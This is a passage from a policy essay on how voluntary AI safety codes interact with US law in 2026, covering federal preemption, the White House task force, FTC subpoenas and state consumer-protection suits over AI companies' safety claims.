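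In June 2026 a House draft proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The state laws that most resemble the voluntary codes cover these same subjects.

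The November elections changed the bill's prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is now rewriting it to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. But neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto, so the president's attitude still affects how seriously companies take the threat of a federal law.

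His administration has sent mixed signals. In September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The June order on testing had already ruled out using its framework to license new models. In October, after more incidents emerged, the president's new task force told companies to report and repair such incidents immediately. Its head, Jay Clayton, said the public wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat", and the task force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*).

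By November, officials on the task force were asking agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Shorouk News (2026). They thought fear of punishment might discourage companies from sharing important information. That concern is reasonable, but companies have less reason to believe the administration's next threat after seeing it threaten unspecified consequences in October and offer relief in November.

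### Broken promises and consumer protection

Even without an AI law, a company can get into legal trouble for breaking a public promise. American consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers, including about things the law doesn't otherwise require. Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts test every model before release, and a hospital buys access to a new model partly for that reason, but the developer skipped the tests. The false claim could be illegal even though the tests were optional. The lawsuit over Nike's statements about its foreign factories relied on the same principle.

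Under federal law, a claim is generally deceptive only if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. Many promises in the voluntary codes would be hard to challenge on this basis. For example, a promise to "work toward" sharing information would be very hard to prove false. A company can also announce that it is dropping a promise before it acts differently, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. A broken promise is strongest as evidence of deception when the company kept claiming to honor it.

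Legal liability for broken promises gives companies a reason to make fewer and vaguer ones. California's SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring large AI developers to publish a safety framework and forbidding them to make false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. The state therefore doesn't have to show that a customer relied on such a statement.

The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The agency is seeking marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, a person familiar with the subpoenas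 told Axios. It also plans to question executives and send demands to other AI organisations.

FTC lawyers can compare a company's marketing materials with its internal records to see whether it did what it told customers. The voluntary codes don't appear in the reported list, but a company that used one in its marketing could face questions about it. When the investigation became public, the FTC hadn't said whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

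On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, eight states sued OpenAI under their own consumer-protection laws. They accuse the company of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The lawsuits focus on harm to children and other vulnerable users but also mention OpenAI's hacking incidents. The states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. No court has ruled on the claims.

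Lawsuits can also change what a company wants from regulation. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media, paying $18 billion and agreeing to new safety measures. It then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

### Do codes delay law or prepare it?

Critics worry that voluntary codes give legislators an excuse to wait. Supporters reply that codes let companies and officials try out rules that can later become law. Héritier and Lehmkuhl describe both patterns. In parts of European clean air policy, voluntary arrangements took over tasks from government. In energy, informal cooperation between national regulators prepared the way for more formal networks.

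The record in the United States gives each side some support. Congress still had no general law on frontier AI more than three years after the White House called its commitments a bridge to government action. But Congress is often slow to regulate technology, so it might not have done more without the commitments. The White House's opposition to the Utah bill fits its general dislike of new AI rules and doesn't show that the codes caused the delay.

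California, where many of the companies that signed the codes have their headquarters, was among the first states to pass a law on frontier AI. That would be unlikely if codes usually delayed law. The state used the companies' own safety frameworks as a starting point. Legislators may find it easier to require a practice that several companies already follow, because the industry can't easily argue that it is impossible. The 2026 accord suggests that its controls might one day become law.

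Codes can also influence the law before any legislature acts. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If most developers hire outside auditors, for example, a court might ask why a developer whose model caused harm hadn't hired one.

The more serious risk is that a code brings a law sooner but makes it weaker. SB 53 adopted the Seoul approach of having companies publish a framework and choose their own thresholds. Legislators who start from a code that companies helped write may never discuss rules the companies left out, such as a duty to stop.

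Governments can limit both delay and dilution by deciding in advance when to review a code and what would count as failure. Similarly, when the European Parliament accepted a faster way of making financial rules, it insisted on a sunset clause that put a time limit on the Commission's powers and gave Parliament regular chances to reconsider them. A government could publish a draft AI law together with a voluntary code and promise to put the law to a vote on a fixed date unless companies had met specific targets.
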